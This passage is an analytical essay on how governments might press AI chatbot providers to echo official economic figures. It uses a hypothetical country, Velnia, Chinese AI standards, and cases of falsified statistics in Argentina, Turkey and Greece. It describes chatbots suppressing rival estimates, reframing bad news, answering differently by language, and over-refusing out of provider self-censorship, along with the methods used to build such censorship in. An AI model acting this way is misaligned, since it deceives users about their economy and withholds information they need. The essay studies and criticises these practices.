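# State pressure on AI systems to echo official economic narratives

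## What it would mean for a chatbot to repeat the official account of the economy

Governments publish most of the numbers that describe an economy, such as inflation, unemployment and growth, and they care how those numbers look. Some have falsified them, stopped publishing them, or punished people who published worse ones. People now ask chatbots about the economy, so a government that pressures statisticians and newspapers has reason to consider pressuring the companies that make chatbots too. No public record shows a government ordering such a company to change its answers about the economy. But pressure can be less direct than an order, and some forms are hard to distinguish from ordinary respect for official statistics.

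In a hypothetical country, Velnia, the statistical office reports that consumer prices rose 9% over the past year. A university group that collects prices every day from supermarket websites finds a rise of 24%. A worker whose pay rose 15% gained about 5.5% in real terms by the first figure and lost about 7% by the second. Gaps of this size have occurred. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) found that online prices in Argentina rose nearly three times as fast as the official index between 2007 and 2011.

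### Four answers, and a fifth

A Velnian asks a chatbot "What is inflation?", meaning the current rate.

Suppose the chatbot answers "9%". That correctly reports what the office published, and the user needs that number if their rent or pension follows the official index. But it may be badly wrong about prices, and the user can't tell from the answer that anyone disputes it. From here on, *deference* means giving an official figure as settled fact, without its source, known disputes or rival estimates. An *official figure* is a number published by a state's statistical office, central bank or ministry.

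The chatbot could also answer that the statistical office reports 9%, that a university index of online prices shows 24%, and that economists dispute the official number. This is the best of the four answers in Velnia's case, though it takes longer to read and leaves some of the judgment to the user. It would be a bad answer if the 24% came from a blogger with a list of ten groceries, because presenting the two figures as equals would give a worthless estimate too much credibility. Published rules from two large AI companies also call for weighing the evidence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls for giving each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent for the chatbot Claude, calls for confidence that matches the evidence, even where this conflicts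 with official scientific or government bodies.

A third possibility is a *refusal* to answer. A refusal contains no false statement, and a model with no current data may be right to decline. But in Velnia every news bulletin reports the 9% figure, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss it leaves it unchallenged. OpenAI's document describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as itself an agenda, because refusing "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

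Lastly, the chatbot might answer only "24%". Like the first answer, this is a single number with no source, though it looks braver. A supermarket index leaves out rent, bus fares and electricity. If those prices have barely changed, Velnians' cost of living has risen by less than 24%.

A fifth answer is that the government has taken firm steps to protect households and price growth is moderating. This is *reframing*, which responds to the question but steers the reader towards the official narrative. In a political example from OpenAI, a model asked for the story of Tiananmen Square describes its monuments and national celebrations but leaves out the 1989 massacre. OpenAI lists this as a violation, alongside a flat refusal. Anthropic rules out "selective emphasis" as a form of deception, and calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

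The *official narrative* is the account of the economy that a government wants the public to accept, and it may not match the government's own figures. Suppose the official inflation rate is 9%, up from 4% a year earlier, while ministers insist on television that prices are under control. A chatbot that quotes both official figures contradicts the official narrative.

*Suppression* means leaving out or refusing unfavourable economic analysis that the system could otherwise give. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) lists refusals, missing key terms and evasive wording as the usual signs of censorship in these systems, but a model may also omit a term because it lacks the information. If the model has no information about the university index, answering "9%" is only deference. If it describes the index when asked in English but omits it when asked in Velnian, suppression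 becomes a serious possibility.

### How an answer is produced

A chatbot's answer results from a series of steps, and a state can intervene at any of them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes these steps in general terms. The most detailed public example of what a state might require at each step is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025.

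In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. What it learns about Velnian prices depends on which numbers appear in that collection, how often, and in what context. A state can add text, remove text, or decide which sources developers may use. Under the Chinese standard, a provider samples each source, which can be an entire web domain, and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category includes "false and harmful information" and content that harms the national image. If Velnia copied the rule and its regulator classed the 24% estimate as false and harmful, developers would have to exclude everything published by a business newspaper that mentioned the estimate in 6% of its articles, including its sports coverage.

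*Post-training* is later training that shapes how the model answers, including what it declines to answer. Developers show the model examples of good answers or reward the answers that raters prefer. Lin explains that post-training changes the same parameters, the numbers inside the model, that hold its knowledge, so it is not the removable layer over a neutral core that people often picture. The Chinese standard requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Providers must also build two test banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. The second has to cover China's political system, image and history. When a model must answer a question about the national image without harming that image, reframing is the easiest option. Pessimism about the economy is not among the listed risks. The nearest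 clause concerns financial information services and other sensitive uses, where the standard counts as a risk any inaccurate content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". If newspapers may print only the 9% figure, that figure is presumably the mainstream perception.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's question. It is the easiest place to intervene. An instruction to cite only the national statistical office for economic data would take a minute to add and no longer to remove. Users do not normally see the system prompt. OpenAI lets outside developers who build on its models override the default of objectivity on an issue, and acknowledges that the end user may not know. It does not allow this where users expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT.

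Many chatbots then search the web and copy passages from what they find into the model's working text. For inflation, this step may matter more than pretraining, since last month's figure is usually newer than the training data. A state can block the university's site, press search engines to rank it lower, or make its own outlets free, plentiful and easy for a machine to read. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that when four older models were given a country's state media, their answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. The size of the effect may be different for price statistics or for current models.

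The last method is an *output filter*, separate software that blocks or deletes an answer after the model has written it. The Chinese standard describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week, so a filter can respond to embarrassing news far faster than retraining can. But filtering is crude, because a user who sees half an answer disappear realizes that something is being withheld.

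How far a restriction reaches depends on the step at which it is added. A filter or system prompt affects only the provider's own service. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the parameters stays with the model wherever it is run. This matters most for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's service. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used both methods on political topics. Lin describes filters in the company's official app on top of censorship in the model itself, and *R1dacted* (2025) found that one of DeepSeek's models still censored some answers when run on Microsoft's cloud. With a closed model, outsiders usually cannot tell which step suppressed an answer.

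### Routes of influence

An answer can change at any of these steps. A government can get someone to change it in four ways, which are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence and bind different companies.

The plainest form of state pressure is a binding order. Suppose a country called Velnia passes a law that only the statistical office may publish inflation estimates, and the regulator tells the chatbot's provider to comply. The order is written, dated and signed, and in some countries a court will hear a challenge to it.

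A licensing or procurement condition makes state permission to operate, or a government contract, depend on how the system behaves. The provider can decline and lose the market. Such conditions are often general, so the provider has to guess how they apply to a question about bread prices. China's standard works partly this way because it supports the filing and registration of AI services.

Informal pressure means threats, requests or favours by officials without a binding legal order. American lawyers often call it jawboning. For example, an official might phone the company, mention that its assistant keeps quoting the university index, and ask in the same call about the permit for the new data centre. There may be no written record. If the assistant's answers change the following week, the company can describe the change as a quality improvement, and may believe this.

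The remaining route needs no contact with the provider. If Velnia fines every newspaper that prints the 24%, a company on another continent will train its model on text that puts inflation at 9%. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, call this "institutional influence", though their evidence comes from politics in general. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual European model, reports that on topics where Russian law penalises dissent, Russian-language web text tends to carry one state-endorsed view because the law has removed the others. The model's developers filtered their Russian data for that reason. A provider can therefore counteract this influence if it knows that the gap exists.

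A provider that expects trouble can censor itself because of any of the first three, or because of what happened to a competitor. It often risks losing far more by answering than by refusing. Suppose questions about inflation bring a company $20,000 a year in Velnia, and losing its licence would cost $50 million. Refusing all of them makes financial sense once the yearly chance that it will lose its licence over those answers exceeds 1 in 2,500. Liu and colleagues expect over-restriction where the law penalises companies for what they let through but not for what they needlessly withhold, because a broad refusal then costs a company less than a careful one. They also note that this over-restriction is hard to see, since researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal. Still, a chatbot that refuses too much loses customers, and even the Chinese standard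 calls for providers to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit illegal content.

### The case for the official figure

A chatbot that gives the official figure of 9% isn't suspect for that alone, because official figures are usually the best available. A statistical office can survey thousands of households, compel firms to report, and follow the same basket of goods for years. Few private groups can do this. In Alberto Cavallo's study, an index of online prices showed that Argentina's official figures understated inflation, but the index closely tracked official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela.

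Independent estimates fail too, sometimes by showing lower inflation than the official figures. In *La inflación sigue bajando*, Domingo Cavallo (2024), a former economy minister, expected Argentina's official monthly inflation for April 2024 to be about 8.5%, three percentage points above an index of online prices. He attributed the gap to regulated utility charges, which were rising fast and which the online index did not capture.

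Some disputes over official figures involve no dishonesty. Fortune's *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (2026) describes an argument over an old price basket that gives weight to DVDs and landline phones and too little to electricity and health care. In other cases, nobody knows the true figure. China's official growth rate for 2024 was 5%. Gordon (2025), in *China's economic data is famously unreliable*, reports that Goldman Sachs and Citigroup arrived at about the same number, while the research firm Rhodium Group calculated 2.8%. Analysts have not generally accepted any alternative measure, so a chatbot that gave 2.8% as the truth would be taking a side in an open argument. Rival numbers can also come from an opposition party or from a fund that has bet against the currency.

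A chatbot that attaches a warning to every official statistic misinforms people in countries with sound statistical offices, and it makes the warning useless where the number really is bad. It can even help a government, because rulers sometimes dislike their own statisticians' honest figures. President Trump, for example, fired the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report in 2025. In such a case, a chatbot that sticks to the official figure contradicts the government's narrative.

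A sensible default is to give the official figure with its publisher and date, along with the rival estimate if there is a serious dispute. An answer that falls short of this may reflect state pressure or just carelessness, and its wording alone will not show which. The test from here on is therefore whether the answer changes because of what a government wants or because of the evidence.

In Velnia, the test is to hold the price data fixed and vary the politics. If the university group finds a mistake and withdraws its 24% inflation estimate, a chatbot that goes back to giving only the official 9% is responding to evidence. If it drops the 24% a week after the ministry's phone call, with no new data, the cause is government pressure. A model that gives only official figures for every country, friend or enemy, passes the test but is still a poor source on inflation. Self-censorship fails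 the test because the provider is acting on a guess about what the government wants. State influence through the media is harder to classify. A model that learned only the 9% is following its evidence, and nobody at the company has done anything wrong, but the evidence is thin because Velnia fined the newspapers. That counts as state influence here, although the provider may never find out about it.

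## Why a government would press AI providers, and why it might not

The argument for expecting governments to press AI providers over economic answers has five premises:

- People judge their rulers by the economy.
- What people believe about the economy affects how they vote, whether they protest, what they buy and where they keep their money.
- Chatbots supply a growing share of those beliefs.
- A few companies run the popular chatbots, and they depend on the state's goodwill.
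- Pressure on these companies is cheap and hard to see.

There is good evidence that people judge rulers by the economy, but much less evidence on how far chatbots shape their beliefs about it. Even a government that accepts all five premises has reasons to leave chatbots alone.

### Rulers and the economy

*Processing macroeconomic signals* (2025) describes it as "common wisdom" among political scientists that voters reward governments for a good economy and punish them for a bad one. But "the economy" covers growth, inflation, unemployment and the stock market, which can move in different directions. A government may therefore care a great deal about a chatbot's answers on inflation and very little about its answers on share prices.

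Rulers who do not face fair elections depend on the economy too. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many of today's autocrats stay in power less by frightening people than by persuading them that the government is competent. In their comparison of public speeches by 18 leaders, words about economic performance made up 2.3% of the total for autocrats of this kind, such as Vladimir Putin and Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, compared with 1.9% for democratic leaders and 1.0% for violent dictators such as Stalin. The sample is small, and speeches show what rulers want to be judged on, which may differ from what people actually judge them on.

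In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) assume that the public cannot observe a ruler's competence directly. People infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and what a better-informed elite tells them, and they revolt if they conclude that the ruler is incompetent. An economist's gloomy forecast is a message from that elite, so an incompetent ruler has reason to block it. Guriev and Treisman also predict that hard times lead rulers who rely on censorship to spend relatively more on censorship and propaganda. If this carries over to chatbots, pressure on providers should increase in a recession.

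But a government can't easily hide a recession from people who have lost their jobs in it. The political scientist Arturas Rozenas, interviewed in Stats and Stories' *How Autocrats Use Statistics*, describes a study of 17 years of news on Russia's state-controlled Channel One. His team expected to find that the channel censored bad economic news but detected no sign of it, although Russian state media did leave out protests and official corruption. Rozenas attributes this to viewers seeing prices in the shops and knowing whether their neighbours can find work. Instead, the channel manipulated who got the credit and blame. It credited Putin with 25% of the good economic news, while the share of bad news it attributed to him was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It put much of the blame on world markets and foreign governments, especially the United States.

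A chatbot pressed to reframe bad economic news would report Velnia's high inflation but blame it on foreign sanctions. A government has more reason to suppress figures that people cannot check for themselves, such as national growth or the public debt.

### Votes, protests and money

A Danish experiment gives unusually direct evidence that economic beliefs change voting intentions. Alt, Lassen and Marshall (2016), in *Credible Sources and Sophisticated Voters*, gave voters an unemployment forecast and randomly varied whether it came from the central bank, the government or the main opposition party. Among people whose expectations the forecast changed, each percentage-point drop in expected unemployment raised the chance of intending to vote for the government by 3.5 percentage points.

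The whole effect came from politically sophisticated voters, whom the researchers identified by how accurately they estimated current unemployment. For them the increase was 6 points. Other voters changed their expectations substantially but not their votes. The sophisticated voters also gave good news less weight when it came from the government than when it came from the central bank or the opposition. Because the people whose votes depend on economic news discount what the government says, a government that wants to persuade them needs a source that looks independent.

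Whether people protest depends partly on what they think other people know. Marching is much more dangerous alone than in a large crowd, so someone who is angry about the economy may stay at home unless they expect others to turn out. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015), in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability*, argue that published economic data make protest easier because each citizen learns how the economy is doing and that everyone else can see the same figures. They measured openness in 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 by whether governments reported 240 variables to the World Bank. Autocracies that reported more had more strikes and demonstrations, and their rulers were more likely to lose power through mass revolt or a transition to democracy.

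The theory gives autocrats a reason to withhold bad figures, but it has several limits. Hollyer and colleagues say that their findings are associations and do not prove causation. They found weaker support for their prediction that openness is most destabilizing when growth is low, which is the prediction most relevant to economic pessimism. Openness was also associated with fewer coups, so a ruler who fears a coup more than mass protest may prefer to publish. In democracies, more data was associated with less unrest. Chatbot answers are also private. A Velnian who learns from a chatbot that prices rose 24% does not know whether the neighbours have asked the same question, so the answer does less to encourage protest than the same figure on a newspaper's front page.

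If a government mainly fears collective action, it should censor organizing more than complaining. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts that could spur people to act together were more likely to be removed than others, but posts that harshly criticized the state were not. By this logic, a government would let a chatbot call growth dismal and blame the state for it, but would not let it help unpaid workers plan a march.

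This finding is a serious objection to expecting pressure over pessimism alone, but it may not apply to criticism the state did not invite. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the sampled posts coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for criticism of its proposals. *Dilemma of Criticism* sets out a rival view, that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Economic performance is one source of that legitimacy, and Chinese authorities have warned economists not to speak ill of the economy.

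Liu and colleagues note that rulers tolerate some criticism because it alerts them to policy failures and grievances. Officials can learn something about a citizen from an angry post about wages but not from a chatbot's gloomy answer, so they lose less by removing the chatbot's answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Chinese models refused some plain criticism as well as requests to mobilize people.

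Beliefs about prices also affect what people do with their money. The best-studied case is Argentina, where the government manipulated official inflation statistics from 2007 to 2015. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that inflation ran between 15% and 30% a year, and that households needed their own estimate of it to sign a rent contract, negotiate wages or decide how to save. A government that could lower those estimates would face smaller wage demands, at least until workers noticed that their pay bought less.

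### Chatbots and the companies that run them

*Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) warns that as AI becomes widely used for finding information, information platforms may become more attractive for states and others to capture. But people who look things up with a chatbot do not necessarily get their view of the economy from it, since they also shop, talk to colleagues and watch the news. A chatbot probably has the most influence on subjects where people have little experience to check its answers against, such as forecasts or the state of the banking system.

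Censorship is easier when there are few providers. In Guriev and Treisman's theory, a state can rule by managing information only if it can dominate the media at a bearable cost. They give examples of governments doing this without visible force. Lee Kuan Yew co-opted shareholders in Singapore's main media companies, whose boards then did the censoring. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left them open to takeover by its allies. An AI company that wants government contracts or permits for data centres is vulnerable to similar pressure. Open-weight models are harder to control this way, since anyone who has already downloaded one can keep using it.

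A foreign company with no business in the country has much less to lose. In May 2019 China blocked several influential British and American news sites. Chen and Han (2022), in *Do the Media Bow to Foreign Economic Powers*, found that the blocked outlets then published more politically sensitive news about China, in a more negative tone, than outlets whose access had not changed. This suggests that the hope of keeping Chinese readers had been restraining them, and that a government loses this leverage once it blocks an outlet. The blocked outlets' reporting on non-sensitive economic topics did not change, either because they had not been softening it or because losing access gave them no reason to stop.

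### Why hidden pressure pays more than open propaganda

How much a user should learn from a report depends on what the source would have said if the truth were different. Suppose a Velnian user thinks there is a 50% chance that the economy is healthy and asks an independent source, which says "healthy" 90% of the time when the economy is healthy and 20% of the time when it is not. In 200 such cases, half of them with a healthy economy, the source says "healthy" 110 times and is right in 90 of those. Hearing "healthy" should therefore raise the user's belief from 50% to 82%.

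A state-bound source, one that has to please the government, says "healthy" 100% of the time when that is true and 95% of the time when it is false. In the same 200 cases, it says "healthy" 195 times and is right in 100 of them, so a user who knows the source is state-bound should become only slightly more confident that the answer is true, going from 50% to 51%. But if the user wrongly thinks a state-bound chatbot is independent, the same answer raises their confidence to 82%.

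Sometimes a source says "weak" instead, which lowers belief to 11% if the user thinks it independent, and to zero if the user knows that it is state-bound. Averaging over both answers gives the user's belief in each situation:

| The chatbot is | Average belief in a healthy economy when it is in fact weak | The same when it is in fact healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| independent | 25% | 75% |
| state-bound, and users know it | 49% | 51% |
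| state-bound, and users think it independent | 78% | 82% |

A government has the strongest incentive to press an AI provider secretly when the economy is weak. Even open control helps it then, because it removes a source that would probably have reported the weakness, but secret control helps far more. When the economy is healthy, the government gains little from secret control, and open control hurts it because people stop believing good news that is true.

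A government gains less from pressing providers when users suspect its influence. A user who thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be independent or state-bound should put the chance that the economy is healthy at 62% after the chatbot says it is. The user should also raise their estimate of the chance that the chatbot is state-bound from 50% to 64%, because state-bound sources give good news more often. *How State-controlled Media Shapes Public Opinion* (Rozenas, Stukal and Syunyaev) builds a model on this idea, in which citizens revise their view of the source and its message at the same time.

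People sometimes discount biased sources by about the right amount. In December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues told Argentines that inflation was 10%, 20% or 30%, and varied whether the figure was official or unofficial. Official figures at the time were about ten percentage points below unofficial ones. People reacted to an official 10% much as they did to an unofficial 20%, and to an official 20% much as to an unofficial 30%. They knew roughly how large the bias was because inflation was high and widely discussed, and rival estimates were easy to find. Users of a secretly biased chatbot have no such information about the size of its bias. In Denmark, less sophisticated voters believed the central bank more than the politicians, but did not distinguish between the government and the opposition.

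The Argentines also reacted nearly twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation. If people elsewhere react the same way, a government gains more by removing a high estimate from a chatbot's answer than by adding a low one. But Cavallo and colleagues discuss the possibility that the manipulation caused this difference.

Some evidence suggests that governments manage to hide censorship. Guriev and Treisman used Gallup polls to compare how people with and without a university education rated their country's media freedom. The two groups agreed where the press was free, but where it was most restricted, people without a degree were almost 8 percentage points more likely to call the media free. The gap is modest, and education is only a rough proxy for being well informed.

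### Reasons to hold back

Governments need accurate information themselves. Freedom House's *The Boomerang Effect of Beijing’s Economic Censorship* argues that suppressing bad news leaves policy mistakes uncorrected and encourages officials to falsify data for the sake of their careers. This argument is strong against falsifying statistics or silencing economists, but weaker against pressing chatbot providers, because a finance ministry can keep accurate figures for its own use while the public gets a more cheerful account. The risk is that other officials, such as those in a provincial government, rely on the same chatbot as the public.

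Investors also punish governments they catch hiding the truth. Argentina's manipulation reduced what the government owed on its inflation-linked bonds, but its own pension funds held most of that debt. The government had to pay much more to borrow, including 15% on debt it sold to Venezuela in 2008. Bank deposits fell, and so much money left the country that the government imposed currency controls in 2011. Yet the manipulation continued until a new government took office in December 2015, so even heavy costs may not deter a government that has already started. Professional investors can also buy their own data, and would hardly notice a chatbot's omission unless someone exposed it.

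Users can switch to another chatbot, but they need a reason to. Freedom House expects tight economic censorship to drive people to uncensored sources, because the economy concerns almost everyone every day. Guriev and Treisman cite research on China which found that people look for ways around a block when the state bans a website outright, but not when it only makes the site harder to reach. A chatbot's refusal to discuss inflation is like the ban and gives users a reason to look elsewhere, while a fluent answer that leaves out a rival estimate does not.

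Leaks are a bigger danger. Employees of Argentina's statistical office publicly disclosed what the government had done to the inflation index, and staff at an AI company could do the same. In the Velnian example, a leak would cut confidence in every later "healthy" answer from 82% to 51%, even in years when it was true. The leak would also be evidence about the economy. If governments secretly press chatbots 60% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% when it is healthy, someone who learned only that the pressure had happened should lower their estimate of the chance that the economy is healthy from 50% to 25%.

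Officials can also argue back publicly. A minister who thinks the university's price index is wrong can publish the objections, and a chatbot that searches the web may then report them. This is lawful, carries no risk of exposure, and improves the chatbot's answer if the objections are good. It works badly for governments that people do not trust or whose objections are weak, and these governments have the most to gain from secret pressure.

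### Preventing panics

Some requests to keep bad economic news out of a chatbot have a respectable purpose. Suppose a Velnian bank owes its depositors 100 million and holds 15 million in cash, with the rest in sound loans that it cannot sell quickly. If a false rumour leads depositors to demand 20 million in one morning, the bank has to close, although it could have paid everyone eventually. A chatbot that passed the rumour on to many customers at once could help cause the failure. Economists disagree about whether publishing even true information always helps. Cavallo and colleagues mention some theoretical work in which it makes people better off and other work in which it can make them worse off.

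A regulator could therefore reasonably ask providers not to repeat unconfirmed claims that a particular bank is failing, and to tell worried users how much of their deposit is insured. But in a bank run, as in a protest, each person's decision depends on what they expect others to do. A government can describe almost any unwelcome news as a threat to stability, so it matters which requests that justification covers.

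The argument for silence applies when a claim is false or unconfirmed and the harm comes from people's reaction to it. If the bank's loans really are bad, silence lets well-connected depositors withdraw first and leaves the losses to everyone else. The argument also doesn't cover the 24% inflation estimate. If that estimate is right, Velnians whose pay rose 15% have already lost purchasing power, and they need to know it when they next negotiate.

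Expecting inflation can help cause it, because workers demand higher pay and shops raise prices in advance. A government might use this to defend hiding the numbers, but hiding them did not calm expectations in Argentina, where households stopped following the official figures and followed the unofficial ones instead. When the Argentine government froze the prices of many goods in 2013, inflation fell significantly, but household expectations did not.

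The justification is also temporary, because confirming or refuting a rumour about one bank should take days. The regulator can announce the rule openly, since people would not withdraw their savings on learning that chatbots do not spread unconfirmed rumours. The justification would not cover a chatbot that still declined to discuss Velnia's banks six months later, or one that avoided discussing them while repeating rumours about banks in a rival country.

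## How governments have manipulated economic statistics, and how they were found out

Argentina's inflation figures from 2007 to 2015 are the best-documented modern case of a government falsifying an economic statistic. Other governments have used milder methods, some of them legal and a few defensible. Outsiders have checked official figures against supermarket prices and satellite images, and sometimes they only had to notice that two official series contradicted each other.

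### Argentina

Inflation in Argentina passed 12% a year in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the national statistical office, INDEC, and removed the people who computed the consumer price index. The Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Indice del alegato fiscal Causa 5197 Manipulacion de datos del Indec* (2024), the prosecutors' outline of their case, lists the harassment and resignations of two statisticians, Clyde Charré de Trabucchi and Graciela Bevacqua. It also lists false releases of the price index for January to August 2007. According to *Online and official price indexes*, official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30%.

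Private economists began pricing small baskets of goods themselves and found much higher inflation. The government replied that their samples were small and unrepresentative, and later began to punish them. In February 2011 Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic commerce, fined several economists 500,000 pesos each, about $120,000 at the time, in letters that threatened them with jail if they kept publishing. According to Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies*, Moreno used a fair-trading law against deceptive data. One firm fined under it, Orlando Ferreres, put inflation at about 25% when INDEC put it at 9.7%. Euromoney counted eight fined consultancies, while Quartz's *Argentines are now allowed to know the real rate of inflation* counted seven.

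Most of the economists stopped publishing. Seven provinces, which depended on federal tax money, announced that they would also stop publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whose immunity protected them from Moreno's fines, released private estimates in their own names. Their inflation figure for March 2013 was 24.43%, compared with the official 10.58%.

The courts eventually sided with the economists. Marval's *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013), a law firm's note, reports that four of the appeal court's five tribunals had annulled fines by May 2013. Marval's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari Review of Rulings That Revoked Fines* (2013) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected three of the government's appeals that October. By then the fines had been discouraging private inflation estimates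 for more than two years.

On 1 February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for breaching its obligation to supply accurate data on prices and output. It gave the government until the end of September to correct the data. In December the IMF noted that Argentina had still not adopted the required measures, although the government was planning a new price index for 2014.

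After the change of government in December 2015, INDEC stopped producing the discredited index before it had a replacement, which left a gap in the official inflation data. Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016), in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, filled this gap for researchers by joining the official index up to 2007 to an index of online prices from then on.

A criminal court convicted Moreno in August 2024, along with Beatriz Paglieri, who had run the price index. The charges included falsifying public documents on seven occasions, and MercoPress (2024) reports the prosecutor's argument that officials had lied to keep reported inflation from exceeding 10%. But the conviction an appeal court upheld in May 2025 was for abuse of authority and destroying public records. In an interview covered in La Nación's *Tenso cruce entre Guillermo Moreno y Romina Manguel*, Moreno claimed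 to have been found innocent of manipulating data. Cappiello (2026), in *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*, reports that the trial court must now decide whether too much time had passed for even this narrower conviction to stand. The proof that the figures were false is therefore mostly statistical.

### How an online price index works

Much of that proof came from Alberto Cavallo, who began collecting Argentine supermarket prices as a doctoral student at Harvard and published a daily index on a website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"). His software collected the prices remotely, so the government could not interfere.

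Web pages mark each product's name and price with the same pieces of code every day, so a program can find them and store them. Cavallo's program did this daily for every product on sale at a large supermarket, an average of about 20,000 products per shop. In Argentina it followed 781 varieties of milk alone. The index then takes three steps:

1. Within a category such as milk, divide each product's price today by its price yesterday, and take the geometric mean of these ratios. For n products with ratios r₁ to rₙ, this is R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).
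2. Multiply the daily values of R together to get an index I for the category.
3. Average the category indexes, weighting each by its share w in the official consumer basket: S = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Suppose the shop sells two kinds of milk, and overnight the price of one rises by 10% while the other stays the same. The geometric mean of the two price ratios is the square root of 1.10 × 1.00, or about 1.049, so the price of milk has risen 4.9%. If the price of bread has risen 2% and households spend three times as much on bread as on milk, the index rises by (4.9 + 3 × 2) ÷ 4, or 2.7%. A product that disappears from the website drops out of the calculation, and a new one enters on its second day, when its price can first be compared with the previous day's.

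Cavallo's method of measuring inflation from online prices came close to the official figures in four of the five countries where he tried it, which suggests that the method did not cause the gap in the fifth, Argentina. *Online and official price indexes* gives average inflation of 3.00% online and 3.19% officially for Chile, and 27.43% and 29.38% for Venezuela, where prices were rising fast. For Argentina, the figures were 20.14% and 8.38%. Between October 2007 and March 2011, the Argentine online index more than doubled, while the official index for the same kinds of goods rose 35%.

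Cavallo then tested three possible explanations for the gap, and none accounted for it. The first was that the supermarket was unusual, but a second one, which sold only online and to richer customers, also had far higher inflation than the official rate. The second was that INDEC had sampled goods under price controls, 597 of which were marked on the website over the period. Their prices rose much faster whenever a control ended, and their average inflation over the whole period was similar to that of the other online indexes. To test whether the two baskets differed, Cavallo rebuilt the official basket of basic foods with 45 carefully matched items and found a rise of 91%, while INDEC reported 31%.

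Although the official inflation series was far too low, it rose and fell with the online series, and an index built from one third of each day's online inflation matched it closely. Cavallo infers from this fit that field staff kept collecting real prices and a few people at the end of the process lowered the total, but other methods could have produced a similar result.

The false index also distorted the poverty rate, which INDEC calculated using food prices. With Cavallo's prices, the rate for early 2011 rises from 9.9% to 25.9%. Other government figures and decisions suggested that inflation was higher than reported. The GDP deflator, which statisticians use to remove inflation from GDP, rose noticeably faster than the consumer index after 2007, although the two had moved together before. In both 2011 and 2012, the government raised the minimum wage by about 25%, which would have been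 extraordinarily generous if inflation had been below 10%.

Online prices have limits as evidence. Cavallo's data covered only food, drink and household goods, which make up between 28% and 49% of the official baskets in the five countries, and came from one shop in one city in each. A single retailer has its own pricing patterns, such as a quarterly sale, so the monthly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. The index also uses the statistical office's weights, so any error in them would affect it too.

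### Turkey and Tanzania

Turkey's dispute over inflation resembles Argentina's, but Turkey's best-known independent figure is also doubtful. It comes from the Inflation Research Group (ENAG), academics led by the economist Veysel Ulusoy, who have published a monthly price index since 2020. In 2021 the state statistical institute, TurkStat, filed a criminal complaint accusing ENAG of misleading the public. A draft law in 2022 would have made it a crime to publish such figures without TurkStat's approval. ENAG kept publishing throughout. President Erdoğan also replaced TurkStat's head in January 2022, weeks after the institute reported the highest inflation in 19 years.

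TurkStat put annual inflation in December 2022 at 64%, the Istanbul Chamber of Commerce put it at 93% for the city, and ENAG put it at 138%. A rough check is to compound the figures over several years and compare them with the exchange rate. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, prices rose about fivefold on TurkStat's figures and about eighteenfold on ENAG's, while the dollar rose nearly fivefold against the lira. If ENAG was right, Turkish prices almost quadrupled in dollars in four years, which is hard to believe. TurkStat's figure may still be too low, but nobody has shown that the institute falsified it.

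In September 2018, Tanzania's parliament amended the Statistics Act to forbid publishing statistics that would invalidate, distort or discredit official ones. Anyone who wanted to publish statistics needed the approval of the National Bureau of Statistics, and offenders faced at least three years in prison, a fine or both. Nobody had to uncover these restrictions, because they were written into the law. The World Bank objected that the law was out of line with international standards, and in June 2019 parliament removed the criminal penalty for publishing independent figures.

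The 2018 law applied to figures that undermined official ones, even if they were correct. A correct estimate of something the government measured badly was therefore the most likely to break it. Bad statistics do harm, as the law's supporters argued, but a statistical office can answer a bad estimate by publishing its own method and data.

### Greece

Greece falsified its borrowing figures, which other governments had a right to inspect. Euro area members report their budget deficits to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and are supposed to keep them below 3% of GDP. In spring 2009 Greece reported a planned deficit of 3.7% for that year. In October a newly elected government put it at 12.5%. A European Commission report in January 2010 found severe irregularities in Greece's data, including incorrect submissions, and concluded that its fiscal statistics were open to political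 pressure.

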